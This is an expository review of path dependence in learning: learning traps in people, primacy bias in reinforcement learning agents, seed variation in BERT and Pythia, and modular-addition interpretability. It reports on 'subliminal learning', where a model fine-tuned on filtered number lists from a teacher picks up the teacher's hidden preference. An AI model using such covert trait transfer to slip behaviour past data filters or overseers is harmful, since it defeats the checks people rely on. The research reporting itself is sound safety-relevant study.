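The benchmark gains that Yamaguchi and colleagues found are harder to dismiss, because starting with ordinary text instead produced almost none. But they didn't vary the scale of the starting weights, and they ran most conditions only once. At three billion parameters, their models also gained nothing on average from brackets in one of the four data mixtures, for reasons they could not identify. Results also vary between languages. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) reports a Danish model that did about 11% worse after bracket training and an Albanian one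 that did about 3% better. There is good evidence that training first on artificial data can help when ordinary text is scarce, but its value when text is plentiful is much less certain.

Language models also quickly lose their skill at the first task. Stern and colleagues kept testing their models on brackets, automata or code after switching to English, and the models began to get worse at these tasks immediately. Mixing the same data in throughout training prevented this but did not significantly improve the models' English.

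A model could lose the ability to predict brackets and still keep a useful tendency to look back through the text. Stern and colleagues doubt that this is the full explanation, because their models also got worse at code, which shares many words with English. But some of what a model learned may remain even when its predictions get worse. An owl that has returned to normal vision no longer uses its shifted map, yet the extra fibres are still there, and the map returns when the owl wears the prisms again. The equivalent test for a language model would be to train it on brackets again and measure whether it learned them faster than a model that had never seen them.

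## First impressions in learners that choose their own data

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose what the learner would see, but outside the laboratory learners often choose for themselves. Someone who dislikes their first oyster may never eat another, and never learn whether the first was typical. An early error can therefore keep a learner from getting the evidence that would correct it, even if the learner draws sensible conclusions from what it sees.

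Suppose an option gives a reward of +1 on 70% of tries and −1 on the other 30%, for an average of +0.4, while skipping it gives 0. If learners drop the option permanently whenever their first try is bad, 30% of them will keep an estimate of −1. The others keep trying it, and their estimates approach +0.4. The average estimate across all learners therefore approaches 0.3 × (−1) + 0.7 × 0.4 = −0.02, which is slightly below the value of skipping, even though the option is better on average.

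Learners who quit only when their average payoff so far falls below zero are more careful than those who give up after one bad try, but even more of them can end up quitting. The same 30% quit after the first try, and another 6.3% quit after a win and two losses. About 43% quit eventually, because later runs of bad luck now count too. Requiring ten tries before anyone may quit cuts this to about 11%.

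Overestimates, unlike underestimates, tend to correct themselves. If a learner's first try of a bad option happens to give a reward of +1, the learner will try it again and soon discover that it is bad. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this asymmetry the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove lid once and then avoids cold ones as well. They offered it as another explanation of why people and organisations seem to avoid risk and resist change. A learner with no dislike of risk may still come to avoid risky options, because these more often make a bad first impression. Denrell, in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, extended the theory to learners who choose a disappointing option less often rather than dropping it.

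Following the rules of probability exactly doesn't prevent the problem. A Bayesian learner with a uniform prior who loses on the first try estimates the chance of a win at 1/3 and the average payoff at −1/3. If all chances of winning are equally common, that average is exactly right across the options that begin with a loss. But a learner who cares only about the next payoff will stop trying the option, even if it is a good one. The learner then gets no more evidence about the option, so the prior's influence doesn't fade.

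A learner who thinks further ahead has a reason to try an option again, since a good option can bring rewards many times. People seem to do this to some extent. Rich and Gureckis (2015), in *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It*, note that the hot stove effect with a single option has been surprisingly hard to produce in the laboratory. Lasting errors are much easier to produce when people have to work out which of several features matter.

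### Learning half of a rule

*The limits of learning* (Rich and Gureckis, 2018) defines a learning trap as a stable false belief that survives extensive experience. In the paper's task, people play a beekeeper and meet cartoon bees that vary in four features, such as number of legs and body pattern. Two of the features determine whether a bee is dangerous. For one player, bees with two legs and a spotted body might be dangerous and all others friendly. Harvesting honey from a friendly bee earns 1 point, and trying to harvest from a dangerous one loses 3. Avoiding a bee leaves the score unchanged, but the player doesn't find out which kind it was.

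*Can losses help attenuate learning traps?* (Li, Gureckis and Hayes, 2021) reports that fewer than 25% of players learned the two-feature rule, while most used a single feature. When the game also showed players what kind of bee they had avoided, most learned the full rule.

Players keep the one-feature rule because it is never wrong about a bee they approach. A player who has lost points to a spotted, two-legged bee might decide that all spotted bees are dangerous. Spotted bees with six legs are harmless, but the player now avoids them, and they are the only bees that could show the rule is wrong. For every four bees, the full rule earns 3 points and the one-feature rule earns 2, so the player does fairly well and has little reason to suspect a mistake.

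The trap depends on which results players see, not just how many. Rich and Gureckis (2015) simulated the task with a standard model of how people learn categories. The simulated learners fell into the trap when they saw results only for the bees they approached, but not when they saw just as many results for bees picked at random. The trap also required selective attention, where the model learns to ignore features that seem not to matter. Selective attention helped when the model saw results for every bee.

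The same paper tested 101 people. In a final round without feedback, those who had seen results only for the bees they approached chose correctly 71.5% of the time, against 81.5% for those who had seen every result. In the first 16 trials, the group with limited feedback had approached more bees than the other group, presumably to learn about them, but they stopped exploring too soon.

The effect is well replicated. A 2021 repeat of the experiment by Rich and Gureckis succeeded, and Li and colleagues found the trap again in a study of 215 adults, where 39% of the players in the original version of the game ended up with a one-feature rule. When they reversed the payoffs, so that three kinds of bee lost the player 1 point and the fourth earned 3, players were much more likely to learn the full rule. Li and colleagues think frequent losses made people more attentive. The asymmetry behind the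 hot stove effect would also explain the improvement. With the payoffs reversed, a player with a one-feature rule approaches too many bees instead of too few, and can discover the mistake because half of those bees lose them a point.

### The same bees in a different order

If early experience causes the trap, changing the order of the first few bees should change how many people fall into it. Liu, Newell and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Relationship Between Early Experience, Selective Attention, and the Formation*, tested this with about 450 adults, who made choices about bees that differed in three features, two of which mattered. Each person made 96 choices with feedback and then 16 without. The researchers arranged only the first 24.

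In the misleading order, players met the dangerous bees before they had seen one particular friendly type, so a single feature seemed to separate safe from dangerous. In the helpful order, they met every friendly type first. Both orders contained the same bees, six of each type. The table gives the percentage of players using a one-feature rule at the end.

| Order of the first 24 bees | Results only for approached bees | Results for every bee |
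|---|---|---|
| Random | 21.3 | 5.3 |
| Misleading | 42.7 | 8.0 |
| Helpful | 28.9 | 3.7 |

The misleading order doubled the number of trapped players, and 72 further choices with the bees in mixed order did not undo this. When players saw every result, the misleading order had little effect. The order of the bees therefore mattered mainly because it changed which bees people later approached. Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with abstract shapes, and the misleading order again trapped more players.

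The helpful order was no better than a random one in the main experiment. In the repeat, it reduced the use of one-feature rules but didn't increase use of the full rule. Liu and colleagues suggest that one large loss within the first few trials may be enough to start the trap, even when people have already met all the friendly types. Early experience seems to narrow people's attention more easily than it widens it.

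### Children who try the bad options

Young children are less likely to fall into this kind of trap. Liquin and Gopnik (2022), in *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults*, replaced the bees with 16 wooden blocks, which had either spots or stripes, in black or white. Participants saw the blocks one at a time and chose whether to put each on a machine. Some blocks, called "zaffs", lit up the machine with a happy face and earned a sticker, or a star for adults. Participants lost two stickers or stars if they put any other block on the machine. In a typical version, every block was a zaff except those with white stripes.

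In a first study of 42 adults, 10% learned the correct rule and 69% settled on a one-feature rule. The main comparison involved 64 children aged four to seven and 45 other adults. The four- and five-year-olds tried 89% of the zaffs, the older children 77% and the adults 70%. The odds of learning the correct rule rather than a one-feature rule were about ten times as high for the younger children as for the adults, and about three times as high for the older children as for the adults.

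Participants guessed what each of the first four blocks would do before they saw the result, and the guesses of children and adults did not differ detectably in optimism. But when the youngest children expected a block to be bad, they tried it anyway about 76% of the time, compared with 6% for adults.

The youngest children earned fewer rewards than the adults because they kept trying blocks that they had good reason to think were bad. They finished with 8.75 stickers on average, while the adults finished with 11.16 stars. Children were also not reliably better than adults at applying the rule to blocks of a new colour, so their advantage may be limited to the blocks they had handled.

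Whether an untested type is worth trying depends on its chance of being good and how many more times it will appear. There were four blocks of each type. Someone who tries a type on its first appearance loses 2 if it is bad. If it is good, they gain 1 then and 1 on each of the three later appearances, or 4 in all. The risk is therefore worth taking if the chance of a good result is above one in three. On the last appearance, they can't use what they learn again, so the chance has to be above two in three. The adults' caution made sense late in the game but was probably too strong at the start. The same reasoning favours exploration in childhood, when there is more time left to use what one learns.

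### Agents that overlearn their first experiences

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent chooses actions, receives rewards and learns to choose actions that bring more reward. Its early habits affect the data it later learns from, as in the bee task. But an agent built from a neural network can also fail because its weights have become hard to change, and researchers found a case of this in 2022.

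Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that store their experiences in a memory called a replay buffer and train on random samples from it. These agents train more on early experiences because those are available for longer. If the buffer keeps everything and each stored experience is equally likely to be sampled at each step, the expected number of times the agent reuses its i-th experience in a run of T steps is proportional to ln(T/i). In a run of a million steps, the agent reuses its 100th experience, on average, about 13 times as often as its 500,000th.

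The team exaggerated this in an agent that was learning to make a simulated four-legged robot run. After the agent had collected 100 experiences, they updated its networks 100,000 times on those alone, then trained it normally, with one update per new experience. It had still not recovered after almost a million new experiences. No one would train an agent this way in practice, but some engineers might choose nine updates per experience to learn more from limited data, and doing that throughout training also led to poor performance.

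Nikishin and colleagues use the term "primacy bias" for this tendency to overfit early experiences at the expense of later learning. Their remedy was to reset some or all of the layers to new random weights at regular intervals while keeping the replay buffer. The table shows the average score for each method with the best settings found, excluding the top and bottom quarters of the results. On the Atari games, a score of 1 matches a human player, and on the robot tasks the maximum is 1,000.

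| Agent | Task | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPR | 26 Atari video games | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| SAC | Simulated robots, from sensor readings | 501 | 656 |
| DrQ | Simulated robots, from images | 569 | 762 |

The agents' scores dropped after each reset but usually recovered within a few thousand steps. On tasks where the original agent had got stuck, the scores then rose above their previous level. On one task that the agent already did well, resets didn't help much. Emptying the replay buffer as well was very harmful, so the agents needed their old experiences even though training on them too early had caused the original problem.

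### When a language model stops trying a method

Developers also use reinforcement learning to improve language models. The model writes several answers to a problem, an automatic check or another model scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. If the model rarely tries a good method, training has few chances to reinforce it.

Suppose a model has two methods for a type of problem, A, which works 60% of the time, and B, which works 90% of the time. It chooses B with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is an adjustable number. The average reward is 0.6 + 0.3p, and its slope with respect to z is 0.3 × p(1 − p). This slope is 0.075 when the model uses both methods equally, but only 0.003 when p is 1%. If training adjusts z in very small steps along this slope, the model always ends up choosing B. However, it takes about nine times as long to start using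 both methods equally if p starts at 0.1% instead of 1%.

Real training estimates the average from a limited number of attempts rather than computing it exactly. If the model writes eight answers and p is 1%, there is a 92% chance that none of them uses method B, in which case the batch contains no evidence about B. So an early preference for A could last a very long time.

The model can still learn method B easily, so this is not a loss of plasticity. If someone gives it a worked example of B as ordinary training text, the slope that makes B more likely is 1 − p, or 0.99, which is more than 300 times as large. But the model almost never produces such examples itself.

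### Bad data or a damaged learner

A learner that chooses its own data can get stuck because its data lack something important, or because it can no longer learn from good data, which could happen if some of its units have become permanently inactive. The two problems look the same from the outside because more experience brings no improvement in either case. Swapping data between learners can help distinguish them.

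| Test | If the data are at fault | If the learner is at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Give a fresh learner the stuck learner's data | It gets stuck too | It learns well |
| Give the stuck learner a successful learner's data | It recovers | It stays stuck |

In the first test, Nikishin and colleagues took an agent that had failed with nine updates per experience and gave its replay buffer to a new agent with random starting weights. Over ten runs, the new agent improved rapidly and came close to the best possible performance. The failed agent had collected enough information to do well but could not use it.

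The new agent could also collect its own experiences, so the old data alone may not have been enough. The failed agent had the same opportunity and the same algorithm, but the new agent had a large and varied set of experiences from its first update, so it could not overfit a handful of them. This is good evidence that the failure lay in the network and came from training hard on too little data. The second test would show whether the failed agent could recover with better data. The results from the agent that trained heavily on 100 experiences suggest that it might not, but that agent was still choosing its own actions, so its later data were probably poor too.

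Neither test is perfect. An agent that trains only on another agent's data may overrate an action the other never tried, and it can't correct the error by trying the action itself. It could then fail even though nothing is wrong with its network. Letting it collect some of its own data avoids this problem but makes the source of any improvement less clear.

Liquin and Gopnik did something similar with people, showing 64 children and 70 adults a fixed set of results instead of letting them choose which blocks to test. Some saw all four types of block, as children typically do when they choose for themselves, and others saw only three, as adults typically do. Among the children, 59% of those who saw four types learned the correct rule, compared with 16% of those who saw three. The figures for adults were 43% and 6%. Children and adults who saw the same evidence did not differ significantly,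 though the comparison can't rule out a modest difference. Adults' usual failure on this task seems to come mostly from the evidence they collect.

These adults had not yet fallen into a trap, but *Decision rule inference limits social escape from learning traps* (Budiono, Hartley and Gureckis, 2025) studied people who had. In five experiments, trapped learners watched a partner who was using the best rule. This helped a significant number of them escape, but most remained trapped. They had to work out the rule from the partner's choices, and many could not, so their failure doesn't show that they were unable to learn from good data. People who see the result for every bee don't have to infer a rule from someone else's choices, and in the experiment by Liu and colleagues, only 8% of them ended up with a one-feature rule, even after the misleading start.

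## Training runs that differ only in their random seed

Training a network twice on the same data with the same settings rarely produces the same weights, because each run has its own random seed. Many of the earlier cases involved an unusual experience, such as a long phase of blurred images. Comparing runs that differ only in their seed shows how much a network's history matters in ordinary training.

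### The effect of changing one weight

In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) measured how small a difference can make two training runs diverge. They trained a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 up to a chosen point, copied it and slightly changed the weights of one copy. They then trained both copies on the same images in the same order and removed all other randomness, so the copies would have stayed identical without the change.

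At the start of training, changing the weights by 0.01% of their usual starting size was enough to send the two copies to different solutions. Changing even a single weight had the same result. These changes had much less effect when made just 0.5% of the way through training. By the halfway point, only changes as large as about 10% of the starting size had a detectable effect.

The term "butterfly effect" comes from the study of chaotic systems such as weather, where small differences grow exponentially. The differences between these networks did not grow exponentially, and the team cannot fully explain how they did grow. In the simpler two-weight network, a tiny nudge at (1, −1) decides whether the network ends up at (1, 1) or (−1, −1), but once it is well on its way to either solution, a nudge of the same size doesn't change which one it reaches.

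### Measuring how different two networks are

The simplest measure is the distance between the two sets of weights, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. It can be misleading, because the networks at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are 2.83 apart but compute the same function.

A second measure, the loss barrier, tests the networks that lie on the straight line between the two. If θ and θ′ are their weights and L is the loss, then

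barrier = the largest value of L(αθ + (1 − α)θ′) − αL(θ) − (1 − α)L(θ′), for α between 0 and 1.

If both networks have a loss of zero, the barrier is the highest loss on the line between them. The line from (1, 1) to (−1, −1) passes through (0, 0), where the loss is ½, so the barrier is 0.5. The loss never exceeds about 0.008 on the line from (1, 1) to (2, ½), another perfect solution. Researchers say two networks are in the same basin if there is no appreciable barrier between them.

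A barrier can also appear because two networks have the same units in a different order. Suppose both networks compute x₁ − x₂. In one, the first unit copies x₁, the second copies x₂, and the output is the first unit minus the second. In the other, the two units are swapped. The averaged network has two identical units whose output weights are both zero, so it always outputs zero. Swapping the units back before averaging would remove the barrier.

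Kwok and colleagues therefore reordered the units of one copy to match the other as closely as possible, then measured the barriers again and found them no lower. Matching generally doesn't reduce the distance between the weights much either. The same method does lower the barriers between networks with unrelated starting weights, so reordered units are probably not the main difference between the two copies, though a better matching method might still lower the barriers between them.

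The team also compared the copies' internal responses to the same images. Earlier and larger changes made the responses less similar. Averaging the outputs of two copies gave higher accuracy when their responses differed more, which suggests that those copies made different mistakes. This did not hold when the team fine-tuned a vision transformer, another type of image network, on CIFAR-100.

Kwok and colleagues found that wider, shallower networks were more stable, as were networks whose learning rate rose more slowly at the start, but combining the two did not remove the barriers. Weight decay and Adam made the copies diverge more, although the same two methods reduced the effect of starting scale in the experiments by Das and colleagues. The two-weight network can show both effects. Mild weight decay erases the difference a² − b² but does not move a network from (1, 1) to (−1, −1). A training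 recipe can therefore erase the scale of the starting weights while chance still determines which of several equally good solutions the network reaches.

Pretrained networks are far more stable during fine-tuning than networks with random weights, but longer pretraining does not always help. On two tests of language understanding, copies of BERT, a language model from Google, had the largest barriers when fine-tuning began from the last pretraining checkpoint. The team suspects the cause is the same fragility Springer and colleagues found in heavily pretrained models.

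### The same test score, but different answers

Two networks in different basins may still behave alike, but in 2020 Thomas McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen reported a case where they behaved differently. They fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs all began with the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the examples and the random starting weights of a new final layer.

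On the standard test, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. The researchers then tested them on sentence pairs where a shortcut fails. The shortcut is to assume that one sentence implies another if it contains all the other's words. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" contains every word of "the lawyer visited the doctor" but does not imply it. On pairs like this, with the subject and object swapped, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%. A model that relied entirely on the shortcut would score 0%. The standard test contains few pairs where the shortcut fails, so models that use it can score nearly the same as models that don't.

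In 2023 Jeevesh Juneja and colleagues connected such differences to basins. Their fine-tuned models formed clusters, with low loss barriers between models in the same cluster and high barriers between clusters. Models in one cluster relied mostly on which words appeared, while those in another relied more on sentence structure.

The effect of the seed on pretraining is less clear, because repeating pretraining takes a lot of compute. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) covers 50 runs of the Pythia language models, with ten seeds for each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy was generally consistent across seeds. Only two runs, both at the largest size, fell clearly outside the usual range, and both had sudden jumps in loss during training.

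Agreement on individual questions was only moderate. The team measured it with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c),

where p is the share of questions on which two models choose the same answer and c is the share expected by chance. The value was about 0.5. If there are four options and the models choose each equally often, c is 25%, so a kappa of 0.5 means that the models agree on 62.5% of the questions. They disagree on more than a third, despite having similar overall scores.

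Some of this disagreement probably reflects guessing, since these models are small and often wrong. But each model was also settling on its own set of answers, rather than changing them at random from one checkpoint to the next. Late in training, its agreement with its own final answers rose steadily, while agreement between seeds stayed at about 0.5.

Changing the seed normally changes both the starting weights and the data order. In *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two. They estimated how far each training example moved a model towards its final weights. Literary texts contributed relatively more early in training, and scientific and technical texts contributed more later. This pattern hardly varied between runs that were supposed to differ only in their starting weights, but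 varied somewhat more between runs with different data orders.

Nishida and colleagues appear to have used the published Pythia models labelled as having different starting weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that these models did not have different weight seeds. If Nishida and colleagues did use them, the small variation between the models is not evidence that starting weights matter less than data order.

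### The dispute over path dependence

Evidence of this kind bears on whether the details of training strongly affect how the final model behaves, especially in situations unlike its training data. Vivek Hebbar and Evan Hubinger raised this question in a 2022 essay, *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, where they described two extreme cases without committing to either.

| Question | If path dependence is high | If path dependence is low |
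|---|---|---|
| Do similar runs produce similar models? | Often not | Yes |
| What happens to mechanisms learned early? | They survive | Better ones often replace them |
| Does a check halfway through training predict the final model? | Usually | Often not |
| Can a small early intervention have a lasting effect? | Yes | Rarely |
| Must laboratories copy each other's methods closely to get the same behaviour? | Yes | No |
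| Can a general rule, such as a preference for simple solutions, predict the outcome? | No, because the order of learning matters | Possibly |

Path dependence could be high if a mechanism that a network learns early removes the error that another mechanism would have learned from, as happens in Kleinman and colleagues' two-pathway network. It could be low if a better mechanism appears late in training and displaces the earlier ones. Runs could then look path-dependent for most of training and still end up alike.

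Path dependence matters for AI safety because some properties may be easier to check in a partly trained model than in a finished one. Suppose researchers can confirm, while a model is still simple, that it answers questions honestly. If path dependence is high, that result is likely to remain valid as the model becomes more capable, but if it is low, later training may replace the mechanism they checked.

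Hebbar and Hubinger suspect that the properties in each column tend to occur together, but they leave open whether, for example, consistency between runs goes with a lack of consistency over time. The PolyPythias results don't answer this. Van der Wal and colleagues found that simple statistics of the weights could identify the two bad runs well before their accuracy fell behind. But they needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict final performance reliably, so a check halfway through would have been of little use for that.

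In the comments on the essay, one reader bet that most current networks have essentially no path dependence, since researchers can replicate results so easily. Another reader disagreed, giving the example of a small network that learned a different boundary between two classes when trained with a penalty on the total size of its weights. Applying the penalty for only about the first 100 steps again produced a different boundary, which lasted for at least 5,000 further steps.

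The reply was that deliberately pushing a network towards another outcome does not show that ordinary variation matters. If random starting weights lead to some outcome only once in 10¹⁵ runs, choosing a training procedure that leads there takes about 50 bits of selection, since 2⁵⁰ is about 10¹⁵. An engineer can easily do this, but someone who trains the network in the normal way will almost certainly never see that outcome. The first reader would therefore not call such a network path-dependent, while the second would.

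The objection is good and also applies to other experiments. Starting a network from weights that have memorised random labels shows that a bad solution exists and that training can stay near it, but not that ordinary starting weights lead there. The 100 BERT models are better evidence of ordinary variation, because nobody chose their seeds to produce a particular result. Kwok and colleagues also didn't choose their small changes to reach a particular solution.

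The two readers' definitions suit different purposes. Someone who wants to know whether test results from one model also apply to a retrained copy needs to know how much models ordinarily vary between seeds. Someone who plans to intervene early in training needs to know whether the intervention's effect lasts. A network could be insensitive to its seed and still respond strongly to an intervention.

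Another comment proposed "low path-dependence for loss, moderate-to-high for specific representations and behaviours". This fits the BERT and Pythia results well. Robert Kirk added that the answer probably varies between training methods, and that low path dependence is hard to prove, because researchers would have to show that two models behave alike on almost every input. For example, the 100 models that McCoy and his colleagues trained seemed nearly interchangeable until the researchers tested them on sentences that revealed their differences.

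### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Networks with different histories can also learn different things from the same new data. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an example they called subliminal learning. They told a language model, the teacher, that it loved a particular animal, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed everything except numbers from the lists and fine-tuned a second model, the student, on them. The student often came to prefer the same animal.

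*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. The model named the cat as its favourite animal in 3.1% of answers before fine-tuning and in 91.1% after fine-tuning on numbers from a copy that preferred cats. A control model trained on numbers from an ordinary copy named the cat in 2.9% of answers, so training on numbers alone did not create the preference.

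A version with handwritten digits is easier to analyse. The teacher has ten outputs for the ten digits and some extra outputs with no assigned meaning. It learns to classify digits using only the first ten. The student then trains to match only the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise, so its training includes no digits or labels. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, a student with the same starting weights as its teacher classified 75.2% of real digits correctly, compared with 9.5% for a student with different starting weights, which is about what guessing would give.

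A network with just two weights, p and q, shows why this can happen. Let its main output be p and its extra output be p + 2q, and let teacher and student both start with p = q = 0. Training on the main task raises the teacher's p to 0.1, which raises its extra output to 0.1. The student then takes one training step towards matching that extra output. The gap is 0.1, and the slopes of the extra output are 1 for p and 2 for q, so at a learning rate of 0.1, the student's p rises by 0.1 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.01 and its q rises by 0.02. The student's main output has moved towards the teacher's, although the student never trained on the main task.

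If the student keeps training until the extra outputs match, its p ends at 0.02, a fifth of the teacher's change. A second, different extra output would determine both weights and let the student copy the full change. In the digit experiment, accuracy also rose sharply as the number of extra outputs grew from one to about five or ten.

If the student starts at p = 0 and q = 1 instead, its extra output is 2, far above the teacher's 0.1, so the same learning rule lowers p by 0.19. The student still gets closer to the teacher overall, but mainly by undoing the difference between their starting weights, and it does not pick up what the teacher learned.

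Cloud and colleagues proved a general version of the result for a shared start. If the teacher has taken one small training step, then a small step by the student to imitate the teacher's outputs will not take it in the opposite direction, whatever inputs they use. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the geometry. Let the teacher's weights differ from the shared start by εΔ, where Δ is a direction of length 1 and ε is the size of the change. If the student's weights change by δ, its squared distance from the teacher changes by

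|δ|² − 2ε(δ · Δ).

For a very small step, the first term is negligible, so the student gets closer whenever δ · Δ is positive, that is, when its step is at least partly in the teacher's direction. For one output with slopes g, training the student to match the teacher under squared error makes δ · Δ proportional to (g · Δ)², which can't be negative.

The proof covers one small step, while real training takes thousands. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) finds that the student's steps in the digit experiment remained weakly but consistently aligned with learning to classify digits, and that this alignment helped cause the transfer.

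### How much a shared start matters

The digit experiment suggests that a shared start is essential, and *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that language models require it too. But a language model's start includes both its random weights before pretraining and everything it learned during pretraining. In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, student models usually shared both with their teachers. Tang and colleagues separated the two by testing pairs of models that shared only some of their history.

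In the table, a student counts as a clear case if it gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control student did. Chance would rarely produce clear cases in more than about 6% of students. The last column gives the median rise in that probability among the clear cases, in percentage points.

| Teacher and student | Clear cases | Median rise |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 |
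| Pythia: same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia: different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia: both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo: same pretrained model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo: same starting weights, different text | 37% | 2.1 |
| OLMo: different starting weights, same text | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo: both different | 37% | 2.5 |

Teacher and student therefore do not need to share a starting point, but the effect is much stronger when they come from the same pretrained model. Among the Pythia models, sharing only the starting weights also strengthened the effect considerably, so those random weights still affected how the models learned after 143,000 steps of pretraining. The OLMo models did not show this pattern, so it may not hold for language models in general.

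Part of the signal is how often a teacher writes particular numbers, which changes with its preference. The team drew numbers at random with the same frequencies, which removed any other pattern in the lists. These numbers still produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo.

A shared history isn't always enough for a teacher to pass a preference to a student. When both came from the same Pythia checkpoint, transfer was weak at checkpoints through much of pretraining, then rose sharply at later ones, even though teachers from early checkpoints had already acquired a strong preference. Checkpoints also differed in whether they worked better as teachers or as students. When students learned from the teacher's full probabilities for each next token rather than from numbers it generated, coming from the same model gave no consistent advantage.

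Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute the effect to LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that freezes a model's weights and trains a small set of additional ones. In their experiments, transfer was strongest with an intermediate number of additional weights and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Transfer also depended on the model's standing instructions. One student trained with Qwen's default instructions named the wolf as its favourite animal 50.4% of the time with those instructions and 12.9% of the time without them.

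The word "artifact" in the title now seems too strong, because Tang and colleagues found transfer in Pythia when they trained all the weights. But the results from Nief and colleagues show that transfer can be fragile. The digit and language experiments may not share a mechanism. According to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), language models acquire the preference by learning to add a fixed pattern to their internal activity. When the researchers let a digit network learn only such fixed additions, its accuracy stayed close to 10%.

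### One rhythm from many circuits

Animals of the same species also differ in their neural circuits while behaving alike. In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder studied how precisely a small circuit must be tuned to work. They used a three-cell model of the circuit that produces a regular rhythm in the stomachs of crabs and lobsters, and tried more than 20 million combinations of connection strengths and electrical properties of the cells.

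Many very different combinations of circuit properties produced almost indistinguishable rhythms. A connection could be weak in one version and strong in another if other properties compensated for the difference. In the two-weight network, a large *a* can likewise make up for a small *b*. The average of several working circuits may not work, just as (0, 0), the point halfway between (1, 1) and (−1, −1), does not.

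The researchers set the simulated circuits' properties directly, so the circuits did not learn or develop. The study therefore shows that many solutions exist, but not that an animal's early history determines which one it gets. Genes, experience and chance could all contribute to that outcome.

As with the BERT models, an unusual test can expose differences that a normal one misses. Marder's laboratory later warmed the same circuit in crab tissue. At ordinary temperatures the rhythms were similar, but at high temperatures they broke down differently from animal to animal.

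## What can be read from a trained network when its history matters

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study a trained network's weights and internal activity to work out how it produces its answers. The work is slow, so they usually study one network closely and hope that their findings apply to others like it. The findings may not apply if another random seed would have led to a different mechanism, just as different crab circuits can produce the same rhythm. The clearest evidence on this question comes from tasks so simple that researchers can follow a network's whole method.

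### Adding on a circle

The most studied of these tasks is modular addition, or clock arithmetic. On a 12-hour clock, 10 + 5 is 3. The network receives the two numbers as arbitrary symbols, with no information about their order or size, and learns from examples which symbol is the sum. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a small transformer had learned to place the numbers around circles and add their angles.

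On an ordinary clock face each hour spans 30°, so 10 sits at 300° and 5 at 150°. These add up to 450°, which is the same direction as 90°, the position of 3. The network scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the total. The right answer scores cos 0° = 1, but its neighbours 2 and 4 score cos 30° = 0.87, so a little noise could cause a mistake.

A second circle with a different spacing makes mistakes less likely. If each step is 150°, then 10 sits at 60°, 5 at 30° and 3 at 90°, so the angles of 10 and 5 still add up to the angle of 3. But 2 and 4 are now 150° away from 3 and score −0.87. The right answer scores a total of 2 over both circles, and no other answer scores more than 1. A circle's spacing determines its frequency, so the first circle has frequency 1 and the second, whose steps are five times as long, has frequency 5. Trained networks usually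 combine several frequencies.

### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues argued in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) that networks combine the two numbers on each circle in one of two ways. The clock method adds the angles, as in the example. This requires multiplication, because cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B. A transformer can use attention to multiply.

The pizza method instead uses the point midway between the two numbers. The midpoint of 10 and 5 lies at 225°, and the midpoint of 1 and 2, which also add up to 3, lies at 45°. These directions are opposite, so both midpoints are on one line through the centre. Every pair that adds up to 3 has its midpoint on that line, and each other sum has its own line, so the lines cut the disc into slices. To find the slice, a network has to double the midpoint's angle. It can do this approximately with absolute values, since |cos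 t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and ordinary units can compute absolute values without attention.

The weakness of the pizza method is pairs on opposite sides of the circle. On the clock face, 10 + 4 is 2 and 9 + 3 is 12, but both midpoints fall exactly at the centre, so this circle can't tell the two sums apart. If A, B and C are the angles of the two inputs and a possible answer, the scores are

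clock: cos(A + B − C)

pizza: |cos((A − B)/2)| · cos(A + B − C).

The extra factor is 0.97 for the neighbours 1 and 2 but 0.26 for 10 and 5, so a pizza network should be less confident about numbers that are far apart on the circle.

Zhong and colleagues checked this in networks that added numbers modulo 59. In a transformer with constant attention, the score for the right answer depended strongly on the distance between the inputs. When the team kept only one of the network's circles, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores, compared with about 75% for the clock formula. In a standard transformer, the score depended much less on distance.

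The team then trained networks with attention that was partly fixed and partly learned. As the learned share rose, the networks switched sharply from the pizza method to the clock method. Wider networks needed a larger learned share to switch, probably because extra width helps the ordinary layers more than it helps attention. The architecture therefore strongly influenced which method the networks learned, although Zhong and colleagues report that changing the starting weights can affect it too. Many networks fitted neither description. Only about a third of the accurate one-layer networks met the team's strict test for circles, and only 6% to 12% of deeper networks did.

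### One method or two

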